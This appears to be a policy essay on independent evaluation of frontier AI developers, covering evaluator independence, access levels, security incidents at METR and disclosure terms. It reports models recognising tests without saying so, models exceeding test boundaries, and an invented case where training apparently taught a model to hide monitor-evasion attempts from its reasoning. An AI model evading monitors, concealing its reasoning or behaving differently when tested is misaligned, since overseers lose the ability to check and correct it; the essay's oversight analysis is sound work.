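The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that frontier developers should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them. It also says that evaluators should keep full editorial control and that their pay should never depend on what they find. A developer could meet all these conditions and still pick the most lenient evaluator available.

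Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to prevent this, along with waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States. The new body would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

Strict independence rules would exclude some of the few people who can do the work. SE Gyges notes that an accountant would generally have a conflict of interest after living with or dating someone at the audited company. Because the field is close-knit, this rule could disqualify many AI evaluators. Applying it to each member of a team, instead of the whole organisation, would exclude fewer of them.

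An evaluator that refuses payment from developers still depends on them financially if it relies on free model usage. When attackers stole one of METR's access keys in March 2026, they used about $600,000 of free credits in three weeks, according to METR (2026). METR did not notice at first, partly because it was used to running very large evaluations. A developer could seriously harm an evaluator that relies on free credits by cutting them off. Large developers could instead pay into a common fund that buys usage for evaluators, though someone would have to decide which evaluators deserve it.

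Evaluators can also take public funding. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risk. The contract reduces METR's dependence on philanthropy but gives it a client with its own interest in how the assessments turn out.

The open letter also asks developers to embed several organisations and let them explain where they disagree. This would make it harder for one friendly evaluator to determine the public's view, but it would also mean admitting more outsiders and using more of a scarce workforce.

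### How much access to guarantee

The European Code of Practice provides for "appropriate" access for evaluators but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match them to three standards mentioned in the Code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" | Minor updates and low-risk models |
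| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "State of the art" | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "More innovative" | Step-changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

Evaluators can misread a result if they do not know how the developer trained the model or set up its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think deeper access would reduce both false alarms and missed dangers because evaluators could repeat and correct their tests. Deeper access would also take up more of the developer's staff time and might delay releases.

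Apollo Research wants more access than this for loss of control, and argues that governments should treat activations, the model's internal signals, as part of state-of-the-art access. Charnock and colleagues wrote about dangerous capabilities, where the evaluator mainly needs to know what a model can do. An evaluator of loss of control also needs to know what the model would do if it did not detect that it was being tested, and the model's answers may not reveal this.

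Apollo Research gives two reasons to examine a model's internal activations: safety training might stop the model from expressing a bad goal without removing the goal, and training can make visible text look safe more easily than it can activations. Models can also recognise that they are being tested without saying so. Anthropic used Natural Language Autoencoders, which describe activations in words, and found signs of this awareness in 16% of the descriptions, even though the model had never mentioned it.

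Apollo Research wants evaluators to have, at a minimum, access to raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, activations, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It also asks for "steerable endpoints", which let evaluators suppress the internal signals associated with being in a test. Anthropic suppressed these signals in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Steering might also disturb other parts of a model's thinking, so evaluators would need to check that they had not caused the misbehaviour themselves.

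Finally, Apollo Research proposes "access parity", under which outside evaluators would get the equivalent of any access the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it. This rule would keep up with new methods. But a developer that rarely looked inside its models would have to give outsiders very little access, and the rule might discourage it from doing so more often. A fixed minimum would therefore still be necessary.

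Apollo Research wrote its proposal with AVERI. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by AVERI's Brundage and colleagues, sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. An evaluator with excellent access to one model might still know too little about the company to give much assurance.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which corresponds to best practice in January 2026, as a baseline for frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Under AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. METR's November assessment had some of these features but was much narrower.

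AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company. An evaluator of loss-of-control risk also has to consider deception by the model, because an honest company could share all its records and still be wrong about its model's goals.

### What deeper access buys

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure how much access helps. They simulated the auditor with a "probe", a small neural network that they trained to do the audit, and varied three resources:

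- Access (*ℓ*) began with the model's output alone (*ℓ* = 0). The next level added its raw scores or word probabilities (*ℓ* = 1), and later ones added its hidden layers one at a time, starting nearest the output.
- Data (*n*) was the number of queries that the auditor could make.
- Compute (*p*) was the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

For each combination, *P*(*ℓ*, *n*, *p*) is the best performance of any probe design tried. Combinations with equal performance lie on a "level curve". If, for example, 100 queries with deep access gave the same performance as 1,000 without it, an auditor could make up for the missing access with 900 more queries. If no number of queries without deep access gave the same performance, the auditor would need the access to match it.

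| Audit task | Models audited | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Mostly data and compute |
| Detect whether a developer reported the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Mostly access, especially to early hidden layers |
| Detect whether a model's reply is a lie | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The first hidden layer made available, plus modest help from data and compute |

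The first result makes sense because the gap between two groups is a difference between averages. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, more queries will give a better estimate of the 15-point gap. A lie is harder to detect from outside, since a false answer can look exactly like an honest one.

The lie detection results support Apollo Research's request for activations, but they don't show that more access is always better. Most of the benefit came from the first hidden layer. When Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on types of lie absent from the training data, extra access sometimes didn't help, but extra compute still did. Evaluators of loss-of-control risk will often have to detect unfamiliar types of lie, because they have few confirmed examples of the deception they fear.

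The study differs greatly from a real assessment. Most of its models were tiny classifiers, and none was an agent trying to sabotage its developer. Better probes might also change the results. Still, the study suggests a useful compromise for negotiators to try, in which a developer that refuses to share every layer instead offers one layer, more queries and more computing power.

This kind of exchange has limits. An evaluator can't discover what training rewarded by sending more queries to the finished model. Goyal and colleagues, who left documents and logs out of their experiments, also point to the limits of the Hugging Face investigation. The investigators had unusually rich records, but they had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, so they could not test their explanation on it.

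The access guaranteed to evaluators should therefore depend on what they are assessing. To assess what agents can do, evaluators need enough time and versions of the model without safeguards. To assess the agents' motives, they also need activations and training records. To assess whether the company could stop the agents, they need permission to attack its monitors.

### When assessments happen and when they expire

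Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, recommend continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter. They would first assess how developers monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. METR took 11 weeks to answer one question at Anthropic, and a quarter has 13 weeks, so a developer would need to host a team almost permanently.

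Brundage and colleagues suggest a mixture of periodic reviews and continuous monitoring, which would be cheaper. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews. Evaluators would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would expire when those assumptions stopped being true.

For example, an evaluator might find that a company's agents could not do much harm, assuming that one monitor covered all of them. If the company then let some agents run outside the monitor, the finding would expire that day, even if the next report was months away. This expiry would work only if the company told the evaluator about the change and the public learned that the finding no longer held.

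### Protecting secrets, and METR's own security failures

Developers' most serious objection to deep access is that evaluators might leak what they see. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) break this worry down into seven risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, which they wrote for a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts from companies, governments and civil society.

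Some of the risks are that an outsider could steal the model, reconstruct its capabilities, tamper with it or get around its safeguards. The other three are accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists after it should have ended. Hurel and colleagues rated the severity of each risk for six types of access, ranging from ordinary queries to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure. They matched the risks with technical, procedural and contractual safeguards, and assigned each one to the developer, the evaluator or both.

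Rating the security risks of each type of access separately is more useful than asking whether evaluators are "secure". An evaluator that can only send queries cannot copy the weights but can lose its access key, so it needs different safeguards from a team that works with model internals. However, the ratings reflect experts' judgement, and there are few public incidents to check them against.

METR's two incidents in 2026 provide a partial check. METR sorts company data into four categories, from published results to highly sensitive information such as details of training and internal incidents. In March, one of its researchers put an AI-written application on a personal server. A flaw disabled the login without warning, and an attacker got an agent on the server to reveal its key for public models. The attacker also installed a separate key to keep access to the server.

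In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models began probing METR's systems and trying to trick its staff. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public website. The database should have held only data from less sensitive models, but it also contained some from sensitive ones. METR took the service down when it learned of the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher eventually found the flaw.

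METR, whose security consultants helped investigate, believes the attackers never reached any sensitive data. In March, barriers inside METR limited the damage because the researcher whose server was compromised had no sensitive access. Luck played a larger part in May, when anyone who discovered the flaw could have reached some sensitive data. The attackers had tried that part of the system in passing.

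The incidents therefore support developers' concern about data that evaluators keep on their own systems. They are a weaker argument against access itself, because a developer can keep its most sensitive material on its own premises. They also show why both sides need to take precautions, since METR had been careless with the key but also had no way to set a spending limit on it.

METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal ones and added spending alerts where possible. It already used six levels of confidentiality to limit what its own staff could learn. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with (METR, 2026).

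Charnock and colleagues mention more precautions from other industries: accounts that expire automatically, rooms where auditors read documents on site, and logs of which files they opened. Secure enclaves, a form of protected computing, could let evaluators analyse a model without exposing sensitive information, but they still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. Brundage and colleagues raise the possibility of having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. This would be risky in an assessment of loss of control if the summariser were closely related to the model being assessed.

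Security also means containing the models that evaluators test. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two outside partners. Protecting documents would not prevent this, so an evaluator that runs dangerous agents should also have to show that it can contain them.

### Who holds the report and who has to act on it

Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary or redacted version of each audit and giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. A board can act quickly, but it is less independent than a regulator because it is responsible for the company's success. A regulator, however, would become another target for spies and might be under political pressure.

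Apollo Research's *Principles* warn that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if developers give the findings little weight. An automatic pause after any serious finding would ensure that findings carried weight, but the developer would then contest every serious finding, and evaluators might avoid strong wording for fear of stopping a product on uncertain evidence.

A graduated response seems more workable. After an ordinary finding, the developer would have to reply publicly by a fixed date. If the evaluator found that agents could probably evade both monitoring and shutdown, it would warn the authority at once, and the authority would decide whether to restrict the model. Officials would still face a difficult judgement, but they would at least have to make it openly.

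METR's joint pilot allowed participants to withdraw silently. The terms of an assessment could instead let the evaluator announce any withdrawal and publish the conclusions it had already reached. Some developers might then refuse to join, so this would work best if participation were compulsory.

### One dispute under three sets of terms

In an invented case, an evaluator working inside a developer called Larkfield compares an early version of a model with the final one. The evaluator gives each version 1,000 tasks that the model could finish more easily by evading a monitor.

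| | Early version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to evade the monitor | 50 | 40 |
| Attempts that the chain of thought mentions | 40 | 2 |
| Share of attempts mentioned | 80% | 5% |

Larkfield has told the public that training reduced the model's misbehaviour by 95%. But it counted only the attempts that the model mentioned in its reasoning, which fell from 40 to 2. The total number of attempts fell by just 20%. The evaluator finds in the training records that an automated grader penalised reasoning that looked bad, and concludes that training may have taught the model to hide its misbehaviour.

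Larkfield says the grader's instructions and the results from the early version are trade secrets. It also disagrees with the evaluator's conclusion, because the final model writes much shorter reasoning about everything and so may mention fewer of its plans, good or bad. The objection is reasonable, and the evaluator could be wrong.

| Terms | What the public learns | What a regulator learns |
|---|---|---|
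| Veto | Nothing new, so the 95% claim stands | Nothing, unless it already knows what to ask for |
| Redaction with disclosure | The conclusion, and that it depends on evidence Larkfield removed | The same, plus a good reason to demand the evidence if it has the power |
| Statute with a neutral decision-maker | The conclusion at once, and most of the figures after a ruling | Everything, on the day Larkfield receives the report |

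Under a veto, Larkfield can block the report. Larkfield might instead let the evaluator publish a milder version, such as a recommendation to "improve measurement of monitor evasion", which would be true but tell readers almost nothing. If the contract let the evaluator say that a review was under way, as Anthropic allowed METR to do, people might notice that no report had appeared, but they would not know why.

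The strongest argument for a veto is that Larkfield might never have opened its training records without one. Its engineers have learned about the problem and may fix it. But other developers that use similar graders will not hear about it, and nobody outside Larkfield can check whether the company has fixed the problem.

Redaction with disclosure lets the evaluator warn the public by publishing its conclusion and stating that the conclusion depends heavily on redacted evidence, much as METR did in its redacted November report on Anthropic. But Larkfield can reply that the evaluator misread that evidence, and readers who cannot see it then have to decide whom to trust.

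In its recent work with Anthropic, METR agreed to let the company redact "any non-public information". If its contract had the same wording, Larkfield could argue that the grader's existence is non-public and that the conclusion reveals it. To prevent this, the contract would have to exempt conclusions about risk from redaction, even if they imply something about how the company trains its models.

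The third set of terms combines features of several laws and proposals, none of which has them all. Larkfield and the authority receive the full report on the same day. The evaluator publishes its conclusion, and a neutral panel with technical advisers has 30 days to rule on the disputed passages. Larkfield must explain what harm publishing each passage would do and offer a substitute, much as a platform must when it objects to a data request under the EU's Digital Services Act.

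Suppose the panel keeps the grader's instructions secret, because a competitor could copy them, but lets the evaluator publish the figures and the fact that the grader penalised reasoning. An outside scientist could then suggest settling the argument by counting how often each version mentions its *harmless* plans. Larkfield's explanation would look much better if those mentions also fell from 80% to 5%, and the evaluator's would if they stayed near 80%. Nobody outside could have suggested this test under a veto, and few people would have known enough to suggest it if the figures had been redacted.

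Meanwhile, the authority can ask for the test to be run before Larkfield gives the model more freedom inside the company, if the law allows it. It could also do nothing, but the public would know it had been warned. The disadvantages are that a government office now holds a copy of Larkfield's secrets, the panel could misjudge what competitors can infer from the figures, and Larkfield might go to court and delay publication for months.

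A developer could accept some of these terms voluntarily. Larkfield's contract could name an outside arbitrator for redactions and let the evaluator send the full report to a regulator. OpenAI has taken a small step in this direction by letting Transluce take disputes to a committee of its foundation's board. An arbitrator from outside the company would be more convincing, but unless a law required one, Larkfield could drop the arbitrator from its next contract.
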